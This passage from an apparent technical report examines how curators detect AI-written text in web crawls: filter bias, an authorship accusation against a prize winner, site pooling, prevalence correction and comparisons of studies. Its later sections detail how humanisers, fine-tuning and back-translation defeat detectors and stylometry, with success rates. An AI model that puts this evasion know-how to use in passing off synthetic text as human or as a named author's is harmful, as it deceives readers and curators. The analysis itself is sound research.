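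A quality filter that kept pages resembling those Reddit users had shared and upvoted had the opposite effect. It removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men but 33.1% of those of Western women. The study shows that a filter can affect groups unequally without anyone designing it to, but it is only indirect evidence about detectors because it counted the people mentioned on pages, not the people who wrote them.

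The size of the imbalance matters as much as its direction. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's data, women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. The list of obscene words would lower that to 21.2%, and the quality filter would raise it to 24.7%. Desklib's bias would cause a real but modest loss. If English learners had written 10% of a collection of human essays, removing 23% of their essays and 15% of everyone else's would reduce their share to 9.1%. Several filters in a row could cause a much larger loss, especially if all of them are more likely to keep standard edited prose.

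### What an accusation costs

The harm is different when a flag leads to an accusation against a named writer. In October 2026, the Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Kundizeza won the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing for the short story "The Blue Fighter". allAfrica's *Caine Prize Launches Investigation Into AI Allegations Against Zimbabwean Winner Kundizeza* (2026) traces the dispute to an article by Vauhini Vara in *The Atlantic*, which reported that Pangram had classified the story as AI-generated, except for an excerpt from someone else's poem.

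Kundizeza denied using AI and said the story drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic crisis. *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that he also objected to doubting his authorship because the story differed from his earlier work, arguing that writers can change style and improve over five years or more. Stylometry partly supports his argument, since changes of genre and period can make one author's writing look like the work of two people.

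The organisers opened a review on October 11, according to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, and upheld the award a month later. Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* that they had interviewed Kundizeza and analysed the metadata of his drafts. The review found "no evidence" of generative AI use, according to a headline from Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review* (2026). The prize will now require AI declarations from shortlisted writers and from publishers who submit stories.

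The interviews and drafts are evidence about how this story was written, while a detector's score shows only how closely the wording resembles synthetic text. Pangram has low error rates on old web pages and admissions essays, but those tests don't measure how often it wrongly flags literary fiction by Zimbabwean writers. The dispute also started a wider argument about whether people were unfairly targeting Black authors with such accusations. One case isn't enough to resolve that, but a test on African fiction from before 2022 would help.

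Even a very low error rate produces false accusations if people check enough texts. Suppose readers run 100,000 honestly written stories through a detector that wrongly flags one in 10,000. They should expect ten false accusations, and the public will hear about those rather than the stories that passed. Prolific writers also face more risk. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of articles and its errors are independent, a journalist with 500 articles has a 39% chance of at least one false flag.

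Having people judge the prose themselves is a weak safeguard. Isley and colleagues gave five admissions officers up to 100 essays each, half of them flagged by GPTZero. The officers' guesses agreed with the detector only moderately, with an AUROC of 0.70. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected of being AI-written, even after the researchers controlled for GPTZero's label and measures of quality, so a reader's suspicion alone can hurt a writer.

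A corpus filter can tolerate false positives that would be unacceptable in an accusation, because they do much less harm. Deleting one human-written page from a collection of billions has almost no effect on the collection, and the page's author usually never finds out. The curator's main concern is whether the errors are concentrated in particular sites, genres or groups. The harm from a false accusation falls on one person, even if most of the detector's other flags were right. If wrongly accusing a writer is 99 times as bad as missing a real case, the earlier formula requires a 99% probability of machine authorship. A precision of 83.5% might be good enough for a filter, but it is far below the level needed for an accusation.

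If a curator publishes a filter's results, readers may treat them as accusations. Visokay and colleagues plan to release their sampled pages with the detector scores and labels for each, which will help other researchers check their work. They state that no detector output is meant as conclusive proof of authorship. But many web pages carry a byline, and a reader who sees a name beside a positive label may ignore that warning. Curators could reduce the risk by removing names, or by publishing error rates for groups of pages and giving individual scores only to researchers who ask for them.

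## Judging whole sites and corpora instead of single documents

Curators seldom need a verdict on every page. They may only want to decide whether to keep a site, or to estimate how much of a corpus is synthetic. For either purpose, they can pool the scores of many pages so that some of the errors on single pages cancel out.

### When pooling helps

Suppose a poor detector flags 70% of synthetic pages and 10% of human-written ones. A curator runs it on 15 pages from each site and labels the site by majority vote. If every site is either entirely synthetic or entirely human, this rule misses 5% of the synthetic sites and wrongly flags about one human site in 30,000.

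The calculation assumes that errors on different pages are independent. If 10% of human sites use a template that makes the detector flag every page, and it never flags the other 90%, the false-positive rate per page is still 10%. But the majority rule then wrongly flags 10% of human sites, and checking 100 pages per site wouldn't lower that rate. Misses can be correlated too. If a site's owner uses a model that the detector can't recognise, all 15 pages will pass.

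### Classifying a site from 15 pages

He and Govindan designed their pipeline to find sites whose prose is mostly synthetic. It has seven steps:

1. Extract the main text of each page with Trafilatura, which drops most menus, sidebars and footers.
2. Keep English pages with at least 200 tokens.
3. Delete lines that don't end in punctuation, then drop pages that don't look like prose, such as those full of repetition or bullet points. The rules come from Dolma, an earlier pretraining corpus.
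4. Drop any page that shares more than half its text with other pages on the same site.
5. Score 15 of the remaining pages with Binoculars. A site with fewer than 15 gets no label.
6. Calculate the nine deciles of the scores, which are the values below which 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of them fall.
7. Feed the deciles to a linear classifier.

The classifier calculates *b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₉*d*₉, where *d*₁ to *d*₉ are the deciles, and labels the site mostly synthetic if the result is above zero. It learns only ten constants, *b* and *w*₁ to *w*₉, which are too few for it to memorise the thousands of sites it trains on. The deciles also show how widely the scores spread, which an average would not.

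For human examples, He and Govindan used 10,000 sites that Common Crawl archived in 2014. To make synthetic ones, they took 1,172 of these sites and had a model describe each page in 50 to 100 words. The model then wrote a new page from the description alone, and they replaced the original text with the model's. They trained the classifier on a random half of the sites and tested it on the other half. They did this 30 times with different splits. The table gives the pipeline's 90th-percentile error rate across the splits as they added each filter.

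| Pages the pipeline could use | Human sites wrongly flagged | Synthetic sites missed |
|---|---|---|
| All English pages | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| Only those with 200 tokens or more | 0.82% | 6.0% |
| Only those that also look like prose | 0.22% | 1.4% |
| Only those that also share at most half their text | 0.12% | 1.5% |

The length and prose filters produced the entire drop in missed sites. Removing duplicated pages then nearly halved the false positives. Pooling pages mattered just as much. With one page per site instead of 15, the pipeline missed 15.2% of synthetic sites and wrongly flagged 0.70% of human ones. Most of the improvement from pooling came from the first five pages.

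He and Govindan also tested sites from two commercial AI website builders, and reported missing one of 45 Wix sites (2.2%) and one of 39 B12 sites (2.6%). All these figures predate the newest models, whose text Binoculars fails to detect, so the pipeline fails on it as well.

Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.12% greatly improves precision. In the earlier example, where 5% of sites were mostly synthetic, a rate of 1% made about one flag in six wrong. At 0.12%, with 98% of the synthetic sites caught, about one flag in 44 would be wrong.

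### What a verdict on a site leaves out

The pipeline can't judge most sites because it needs 15 suitable pages from each. Of about 1.3 million sites that He and Govindan drew at random from crawls between 2020 and July 2026, only 117,069 (9%) had that many. A curator would need another method for the rest, which include small sites, sites in other languages and sites that load their text with scripts.

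The pipeline is also designed to ignore AI editing. When He and Govindan had models polish the human text on 328 sites, it labelled at most three of them mostly synthetic in any split. A site that passes may therefore have had a chatbot revise every page.

Sites that mix human and synthetic pages are harder to judge, because the tests didn't include any. If a site published human articles until 2022 and synthetic ones afterwards, a sample of 15 pages from all years could be classified as either human or synthetic. A curator should classify the two periods separately, and the change-of-writer test can help find sites that need to be split this way.

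A site's age doesn't guarantee that its text is human-written either. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing and classified 2,470 of the sites it returned as mostly synthetic. Two thirds of those existed before 2023, and about a third of the older sites had been dormant or nearly empty. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

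Pooling can extend from sites to owners, but the evidence for that is weaker. He and Govindan linked sites through shared advertising accounts and affiliate tags. Of the 85 groups they found, 24 also contained sites that were not mostly synthetic. Sharing an owner with a mostly synthetic site is therefore a good reason to check a site, but not to delete it without reading it.

The pipeline classified 2.0% of sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022 as mostly synthetic. The share rose to 25.0% for the first half of 2025 and was 20.9% for early 2026. He and Govindan suspect the share dipped because Binoculars misses text from newer models, and they treat all their figures as lower bounds.

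### Estimating prevalence from imperfect flags

To find out how much of a corpus is synthetic, a curator doesn't have to trust any single flag. It is enough to know the detector's error rates. For prevalence *π*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of documents that the detector flags is

flag rate = *πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*

Solving for *π* gives the correction:

*π* = (flag rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

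Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the earlier example of a million documents, Open Pangram flagged 207,000, or 20.7%. With a false-positive rate of 4.5% and a sensitivity of 72%, the correction gives (0.207 − 0.045)/(0.72 − 0.045) = 0.24, or 24%. This total is right even though the detector wrongly flagged 34,200 documents and missed 67,200, and the curator can't tell which ones.

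This estimate is right only if the error rates are accurate. The same flags would imply a prevalence of 36% if the sensitivity were really 50%, or 17% if the false-positive rate were really 10%. Sampling error matters much less, since a random sample of 10,000 independent pages gives a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. Curators will therefore usually gain more from measuring the error rates carefully than from scoring more pages.

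Estimating the share of synthetic pages requires separate error rates for each kind of page. Open Pangram wrongly flags 28.5% of human-written bilingual pages, so if 20% of a site's bilingual pages were synthetic, it would flag about 37% of them. Correcting that figure with the 4.5% false-positive rate for English-only pages would give an estimated prevalence of 48% instead of 20%.

The correction can also return a negative number. If the detector flagged 4% of an early crawl, the formula would give −0.7%, which means the flags provide no evidence of synthetic text.

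Weixin Liang and colleagues, whose work Visokay and colleagues summarise, estimated the share of model-modified scientific abstracts from changes in word frequencies, without flagging individual abstracts. If a word appears in 1% of human abstracts, 5% of synthetic ones and 2% of those in a collection, the same formula gives a synthetic share of (0.02 − 0.01)/(0.05 − 0.01), or 25%.

This works only while both frequencies stay constant, and on the web they change. In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) counted words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", in pages published after ChatGPT's release. They found 25.7 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2024 and 26.0 in 2026. Over the same period, em dashes rose from 5.3 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. A curator would have seen almost no growth in synthetic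 text from the vocabulary, but might have concluded from the em dashes that it had doubled.

### About a quarter of pages

Visokay and colleagues built the correction into a much larger statistical model. They sampled 5,118,347 pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, each with at least 500 characters of extracted text. Because a simple random sample would contain few pages from the best-connected sites, they sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank and took every domain in the top tier. PageRank scores a domain by how many other domains link to it and how important those domains are.

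The model treats each page's true status as unknown. For English pages it uses flags from both Open Pangram and Binoculars. If the detectors make independent errors, the share of pages that both flag is

*πs*₁*s*₂ + (1 − *π*)*f*₁*f*₂

with similar formulas for pages that only one flags or neither does. The model estimates prevalence and error rates together. Pages from before 2022 provide most of the evidence on false positives, and benchmarks provide evidence on sensitivity. Because the method is Bayesian, it starts with a plausible range for each unknown and narrows it as the data allow. Finally, it weights each kind of page by how common it is in Common Crawl.

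For August 2026, the model estimates that 23.6% of eligible pages were AI-generated or AI-edited, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. Growth has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. The average hides large differences:

| Pages in August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
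| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Top PageRank tier | 11.6% |
| Bottom PageRank tier | 27.5% |

These groups overlap, so a low figure for .gov could come from its mix of languages or page lengths. Visokay and colleagues recalculated the figures as if every group had the same mix. The gap between .com and .gov shrank only from 23.6 to 18.9 points, so if the model is right, differences in language and page length don't explain most of it.

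However, the credible interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes that each detector's error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. Assuming no change in error rates, the estimate is 27.7%, but the fit to the data is much worse. In a small trial that let the false-positive rate keep drifting, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, because new flags could be counted as new false positives. The flags alone aren't enough to tell whether synthetic text increased or human writing changed in a way that sets off Open Pangram more often.

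If 24% of pages were synthetic, the benchmark error rates imply that Binoculars would flag about 61% of the English pages that Open Pangram flags. In recent crawls, it flagged only 8% to 13% of them. This is probably because Binoculars misses most text from several newer models. If so, it provides little independent check on the prevalence estimate, which depends almost entirely on Open Pangram.

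The model's estimates also seem to be based on a very high sensitivity for Open Pangram. The model's reported calibration implies that the detector catches at least 97% of AI-generated or AI-edited English pages before the adjustment for later years, and over 90% after it. On the RAID benchmark, the detector caught 72%. Its sensitivity on the web may be higher, since RAID includes many old models that few sites would use now. But if 72% were right, the simple correction would put the share for English pages roughly 30% higher.

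For pages without English, the model relies only on Open Pangram's flags, and its figure for the detector's sensitivity comes from texts by 2023 language models in a few languages. Estimates of the AI share for these pages range from 13% to 18% across versions of the model, excluding the version with no change in error rates. There is good evidence that these pages contain less AI text than English pages, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

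### Why other studies found 10% and 35%

Bestvater and colleagues sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls and ran Open Pangram on them. In the July 2026 crawl, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Using the same detector, Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33% for English-only pages a month later.

Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. Pew scored Common Crawl's plain-text version of each page, which keeps menus and footers, and set no minimum length. Visokay and colleagues estimate that Open Pangram would flag 13% to 19% of English pages under those conditions. Pew's 10% is below that range, although they describe the range as bracketing it, so something else must also contribute to the gap.

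The rule for flagging a page is one possible explanation. Pew's rule flagged about 1% of English pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% for Visokay and colleagues, so it was probably stricter. Pew also reported the share of pages flagged without correcting for detection errors. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 72%, the correction would raise a share of 10% to about 13%.

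Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* checks whether the rise is real by also running a commercial detector, Pangram 3.3, on 62,370 of the pages, from seven crawls. Pangram 3.3 showed a similar increase. Pangram 4 shared none of Open Pangram's mistakes on old pages, and if the same is true of Pangram 3.3, growing false positives probably don't explain the trend. Open Pangram and Pangram 3.3 gave the same answer for 96% of pages, but they would have agreed on about 90% by chance because both flag few pages. Their totals are therefore more trustworthy than their classifications of single pages.

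The higher figures are for new pages, not everything online. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled addresses from the Internet Archive and took the oldest copy of each. They ran Pangram 3 on the longest paragraph if it was in English and had at least 100 words. The share of newly published websites it classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted reached about 35% by mid-2025.

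| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the archive, mid-2025 | 35% |
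| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in early 2026, mostly synthetic | 21% |

The 10% and 35% figures can both be right. For example, if 290 of every 1,000 pages date from after ChatGPT's release and 35% of those contain AI text, that is about 100 pages, or 10% of the total.

The two 35% figures match partly by coincidence. Pew's covers everything published between late 2022 and July 2026, while the other covers pages new in mid-2025. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples had a publication date in their HTML, and sites that provide dates may use AI more or less than others. Dolezal and colleagues took one address per site, so tiny sites count as much as huge ones. That probably raises their figure, since Visokay and colleagues found the most AI text on the least connected domains.

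None of these figures measures the share of synthetic text in a pretraining corpus. Filtering changes that share, and developers measure corpora in tokens rather than pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30% of pages with 300 words or more contain AI text, compared with 15% of those under 150 words, although detectors also miss more AI text in short texts. A corpus that drops short pages could therefore contain a higher share of synthetic text than the crawl it came from. Finding out requires scoring a random sample of the finished corpus and applying the correction.

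### Scoring a corpus without a document detector

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, tried a different approach, which compares a corpus's overall statistics with those of clean text. The curator needs a reference sample from before chatbots but no synthetic examples. The program measures three features of each document:

- **Vocabulary range:** the type-token ratio, which should be lower in synthetic text.
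- **Loss of rare phrases:** how steeply frequency falls from the commonest word sequences to the rarest. It should fall more steeply in synthetic text.
- **Disagreement between models:** how much three small language models differ in their average surprise at the text. They should differ less on synthetic text.

The program averages each feature over the corpus, leaving out the most extreme 10% of documents at each end. It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance from the clean reference:

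score = √[(*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)]

Here *f* is the list of three averages, *μ* is the same list for clean text, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies in clean text and how the features vary together. If the features were unrelated, the score would be the square root of the sum of their squared z-scores, so z-scores of −2, +1 and −2 would give 3. The matrix also prevents double counting when features are correlated. Two features with z-scores of −2 give a score of 2.83 if they are unrelated, but only 2.11 if their correlation in clean text is 0.8.

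Squaring discards the direction of each difference, so a corpus with an unusually rich vocabulary can score as high as one with an unusually poor vocabulary. A curator should check which feature raised the score and whether that feature was unusually high or low.

The best-supported result is that the threshold should be set on different documents from those used to calculate *μ* and Σ. Myakala and colleagues aimed to flag 5% of clean documents. When they set the threshold on the same 15 documents used to calculate *μ* and Σ, the program flagged 21.1% of the clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical documents. The rate fell to 4.4% when they set the threshold by repeated random draws from a separate pool of 100 documents. This probably applies to other detectors, but all the "clean" documents except the source code came from templates.

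The evidence that the score finds synthetic text is weak. Myakala and colleagues built 36 tiny corpora by mixing a few clean sentences with six repetitive templates, then ranked them by score. The ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the true share of contamination, but vocabulary range alone did better, at 0.97. Repetitive templates are easy to detect by measuring vocabulary, but real synthetic text may be harder. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month's pages and how uniform their style was.

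In a test on text from four language models, the score distinguished single model-written documents from human ones with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.96, even when the researchers kept related models out of the scoring panel. Each test had only 12 model-written and 12 human documents, and results varied by 0.05 to 0.15 between runs. The largest of the four models had 135 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

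Myakala and colleagues also tested whether removing the highest-scoring text improves a model. They hid eight invented facts in a collection of 37 small pieces of text, 70% of it contaminated, and trained a small model on what remained after each round of pruning. Before any pruning, the model recalled all eight facts with one kind of contamination and seven with another. The test can't show whether pruning helps, because there was no damage to repair. After they removed 75% of the pieces, recall fell to six and five facts respectively, because the program had started deleting the facts themselves.

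The three language models make the program slow. On one processor core, scoring a billion tokens would take 155 to 294 days, and a trillion-token corpus would take a thousand times as long. Running the models only on borderline text cuts the time by about 62%, and graphics processors would cut it further.

Myakala and colleagues have not yet compared their score with the obvious alternative of running Binoculars or a similar detector on every document and averaging the results. Until someone does, a curator has little reason to prefer their score to a corrected flag rate.

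## How well the methods hold up against disguise

Most tests of detectors and stylometry use text that nobody has tried to disguise. The measured error rates can be far too low for text whose publisher wants it to pass as human writing or as the work of a particular person.

### How much disguise to expect in a crawl

Many publishers of synthetic text, such as shops that fill their product pages with chatbot prose, have no reason to hide it. Content farms have more to lose if people notice, because they depend on search engines and advertisers. Masrour (2025), in *Pangram can now detect AI humanizers*, names search-optimisation professionals as customers of humanisers, tools that rewrite synthetic text so that detectors classify it as human. Students also use them, but their essays seldom reach the public web.

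Nobody appears to have measured how much crawled text has been through a humaniser, but indirect evidence suggests that most synthetic pages have not. In ordinary Bing searches, He and Govindan found many mostly synthetic sites, which suggests that publishers can reach readers without hiding their prose from a detector. This evidence is biased, though, because the count would have missed well-disguised sites.

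People also plant text under another person's name, but the known cases show little sign that anyone tried to copy a style. The new owners of TUAW put real writers' names on rewritten articles, and "Ervin B. Hoskins" had no earlier writing to match. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) mentions "A Gay Girl in Damascus", a blog that an American wrote while posing as a Syrian woman. Investigators exposed it by other means, and stylometry then showed a strong resemblance to the American's own writing.

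### People who hide or imitate a style

Brennan and colleagues also tested whether people could deliberately disguise their writing. They recruited 45 people online, none chosen for writing skill, and collected at least 6,500 words of each person's earlier formal prose. Each participant then wrote two passages of about 500 words. In one, they described their neighbourhood while deliberately altering their style. In the other, they narrated their day in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, after reading 2,500 words of *The Road*. The task took about an hour.

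With 40 candidates, the best of three attribution programs identified the right author for about 82% of ordinary passages. On the disguised neighbourhood descriptions, two of the programs did no better than chance and the best did only slightly better. When McCarthy was among the candidates, the programs attributed up to 67% of the imitations of his style to him. The program that used the most features (557) was generally about half as likely as the others to make that mistake.

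That comparison exaggerates the effect of disguise. The ordinary passages came from the same collections of essays and reports as the training text, so a program could identify authors partly by their subjects. The disguised passages were on new subjects, which would have lowered accuracy even if nobody had changed style. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, therefore repeated the test with a control group. They asked 65 new participants to describe their neighbourhoods, randomly assigning each to hide their style, imitate McCarthy or write normally. They also used Google Translate to translate the normal essays into another language and back.

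| Essay | Correct with 5 candidates | With 10 | With 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written normally | 49% | 37% | 32% |
| Translated into Japanese and back | 35% | 24% | 21% |
| Imitating McCarthy | 35% | 22% | 19% |
| Style hidden | 29% | 14% | 7% |
| Guessing | 20% | 10% | 7% |

Disguise still works, but with ten candidates the program already misattributed most of the undisguised essays. A curator who finds that an article doesn't match its byline should therefore suspect a change of subject much more than a deliberate disguise. The groups were also small, with only 17 people imitating McCarthy, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. In the original experiment, imitating another writer reduced the best program's accuracy more than hiding one's own style did.

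The translation result matters even where nobody is hiding anything, because a publisher who translates an article for convenience may now remove much of its author's style. Brennan and colleagues had found that translation disguised authorship poorly and often ruined the meaning. One McCarthy sentence, about things staying in your head forever, came back as "You are dead, that there always is set". Translation software has since improved, and Wang, Juola and Riddell found that it rarely changed the meaning drastically.

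In principle, very small changes can be enough to disguise who wrote a text. Brennan and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which Gary Kacmarcik and Michael Gamon changed the attribution of the disputed *Federalist* essays from Madison to Hamilton with 14 changes per thousand words. They altered the word counts, not the essays, so the study shows how sensitive an attribution can be, but not that anyone could make the changes and keep the prose readable.

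### Language models that imitate an author

A language model can imitate an author from a few samples in its prompt, but so far its imitations seem to fool authorship methods less often than one might expect. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* found this for verification. Similarly, Mikros found that GPT-4o's imitations of an author grouped together, apart from the author's real work. The gap may be closing, since a study of Japanese text found the style of OpenAI's o1 closer to human style than GPT-4o's.

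Detectors only have to recognise that a machine wrote a text, but they miss more when the machine imitates a particular author. In Epoch AI's test, each model saw five passages by the author it had to imitate. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, although all three caught nearly everything written from a basic prompt.

Miss rates differed greatly between genres, which the averages don't show. Pangram missed 1% of the imitated fiction but 25% of the imitated scientific writing, including 16 of 33 scientific passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of those misses were "mixed" verdicts, and counting such verdicts as detections lowers Pangram's overall miss rate from 10% to 6%.

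Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on chosen text, has a much larger effect than prompting. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of 30 authors. They compared excerpts of up to 450 words from these models with excerpts from ordinary chatbots given only instructions and examples.

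| Detector | Prompted imitations caught | Fine-tuned imitations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97% | 3% |
| GPTZero | 91% | 0% |

Neither detector flagged any of the human excerpts. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed habits, such as the heavy use of clichés, that had made the prompted text easy to recognise. This fits a finding cited in *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) that text from base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as chatbots, also looks human to commercial detectors. Detectors may therefore be recognising the style that chatbot training produces more than anything common to all machine prose.

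Readers with graduate degrees in creative writing also preferred the fine-tuned excerpts. By the study's estimate, they would choose them over human-written excerpts as closer to the author's style 74% of the time. But the human-written excerpts were imitations by trained writers, not the authors' own work, so the result doesn't show that a verification program would accept the fine-tuned text as genuine.

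The median cost, including 100,000 words of output, was $81 per author, which would hardly deter a forger. The detectors were 2025 versions, and current ones may do better, but a curator still has no good reason to trust a "human" verdict on a supposed lost story by a famous novelist.

### What humanisers do to a text

Ordinary rewriting by a model is enough to defeat detectors based on likelihood scores. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) cites a benchmark in which Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, at a false-positive rate of 1%, caught 91% to 94% of text that a model had written outright but only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten.

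Humanisers vary widely in how well they evade detection. A public leaderboard compares 11 commercial humanisers by running each on the same 33 synthetic texts and scoring the results with seven commercial detectors. In October 2026, the detectors' average probability of human authorship ranged from 0.13 for the least successful humaniser to 0.96 for the most successful, and was at least 0.60 for nine of the 11.

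The rewriting also damages the content. Twenty of the leaderboard's texts contained numbers, names or quoted phrases that a program could check. Depending on the tool, rewriting changed or dropped at least one of these items in 35% to 65% of the texts. Many of the changes affected sample phrases in quotation marks, where rewording does little harm. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. Two tools each altered 13 of 56 numbers. A humanised page may therefore be worse training material than the synthetic page it came from, because it can contain new factual errors.

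*Humanized but Still True?* also tests detectors on 92 passages from US federal agencies. For each human original, a model wrote a version in stereotypical chatbot prose, and an open humaniser then rewrote that version four times. The table gives each detector's AUROC for distinguishing the human originals from the two kinds of machine text.

| Detector | Before humanising | After humanising |
|---|---|---|
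| Jev | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| RADAR | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Binoculars | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Humanising made the text easier for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT to recognise, although the tool is meant to do the opposite. Before any disguise, both detectors were close to guessing, and they did worse than guessing on the drafts by 2026 models, so the choice of model had already reduced their accuracy more than a humaniser could.

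Jev did much better, although it is a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to the answers to a question and was not trained as a detector. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 73% of the drafts and 57% of the humanised versions. But at its default threshold, it flagged 24% of the human originals, far too many for a corpus filter. RADAR was trained against a paraphrasing program, yet at the same false-positive rate it caught only 5% of the humanised versions, no better than chance.

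### Why tests of Pangram disagree

Results for Pangram differ far more widely. The Decoder reports that in the company's own test, Pangram 4 caught the AI component in text from 13 common humanisers 98.83% of the time. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier version missed more than 96% of humanised text.

Karr and colleagues started with 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Gemini 3 Flash produced three versions of each: a rewrite based on the abstract alone, a rewrite based on the abstract and the full article, and a new abstract written from the article. A commercial humaniser, Undetectable AI, then processed everything. The table shows the share of Gemini's versions that each detector flagged.

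| Abstracts | Detector | Before humanising | After humanising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–15 | Pangram 3.2 | 80.6% | 1.5% |
| 2013–15 | GPTZero | 55.8% | 4.0% |
| 2023–25 | Pangram 3.2 | 86.5% | 3.4% |
| 2023–25 | GPTZero | 61.6% | 3.9% |

Labels explain little of the disagreement. Two thirds of the versions were rewrites of human abstracts, which a detector might reasonably call AI-assisted instead of AI-written, and Karr and colleagues counted any score below 0.5 as a miss. But Pangram's average score for the recent abstracts after humanising was only 0.03 to 0.04, well inside the range the company now labels human. Even if all the versions it still flagged were completely new abstracts, Pangram would have caught only about one in ten of the new ones.

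The choice of humaniser probably matters more. Karr and colleagues used one tool with one group of settings, while Pangram's figure covers 13 tools. Undetectable AI was also the hardest to detect of the 20 tools in Pangram's August 2025 results, though Pangram still reported catching 90.3% of its output. On the October 2026 leaderboard, it was the least successful of the 11 humanisers. Detectors have therefore missed almost all of Undetectable AI's text in one test and caught it easily in another, presumably because the tool, its settings and the detectors all differed.

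Pangram's versions also differ greatly. Pangram said that version 3.2, the one used in the abstract study, caught four times as much of its internal set of humanised text as version 3.1. Taken literally, that means 3.1 caught at most 25% of the set. Yet in 2025 the company had reported catching over 90% of humanised text from every tool. Apparently humanisers had improved a lot since then, or at least those in the internal test had. Masrour and colleagues list a further improvement on humanised text in version 3.3, and Pangram 4 is six times larger than its predecessor.

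The type of text may also have contributed to the gap. The abstracts in this study averaged only 180 words before humanising, and Huang and colleagues found Pangram 4 weak on short passages from research papers. Running Pangram 4 on the same humanised abstracts would show how much of the gap comes from the detector's version.

Pangram seems to resist humanisers better than its competitors. In Masrour's test of January 2025, humanising cut GPTZero's detection rate from 95.6% to 34.5% and Binoculars' from 94.4% to 29.7%, but Pangram's only from 100% to 93.7%. Masrour works for Pangram, but the independent study *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* also found that Pangram held up against a humaniser called StealthGPT, while GPTZero missed about half or more of its output. A curator can reasonably prefer Pangram, but should not rely on any published rate for long, because the makers of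 detectors and humanisers update their products every few months.

In the abstract study, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones after Gemini had rewritten them from their text alone. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues call this light editing and conclude that people who edit honestly run a greater risk of being flagged than people who use a humaniser.

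The comparison is sound, but the editing was more than "light", because the prompt asked Gemini to rewrite the abstract and make it sound more human. Pangram correctly detected that a model had reworded the text, and it flagged none of the 306 original abstracts from 2013–15. The results provide little evidence about text in which a tool only fixed mistakes, which Open Pangram mostly classifies as human.

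A corpus filter set this way would remove many abstracts that report researchers' own findings because a model had reworded them, but keep wholly synthetic abstracts that a good humaniser had rewritten. Disguise also biases estimates of prevalence downward. Suppose 24% of pages are synthetic and a detector catches 87% of undisguised synthetic pages but 3% of humanised ones, with no false positives. If a tenth of the synthetic pages are humanised, a curator who corrects for a sensitivity of 87% will estimate a prevalence of 21.7%. If half are humanised, the estimate falls to 12.4%.

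### A limit on every possible detector

Better training can't always recover the accuracy that detectors lose to disguise. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) proves a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, which is the largest gap that any possible flagging rule achieves between the share of machine texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. TV is 0 if the two kinds of text are indistinguishable and 1 if some rule separates them perfectly.

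It follows that a detector's sensitivity can never exceed its false-positive rate plus TV. Averaging this ceiling over all false-positive rates gives the limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ ∫₀¹ min(*x* + TV, 1) d*x* = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

where *x* is the false-positive rate.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
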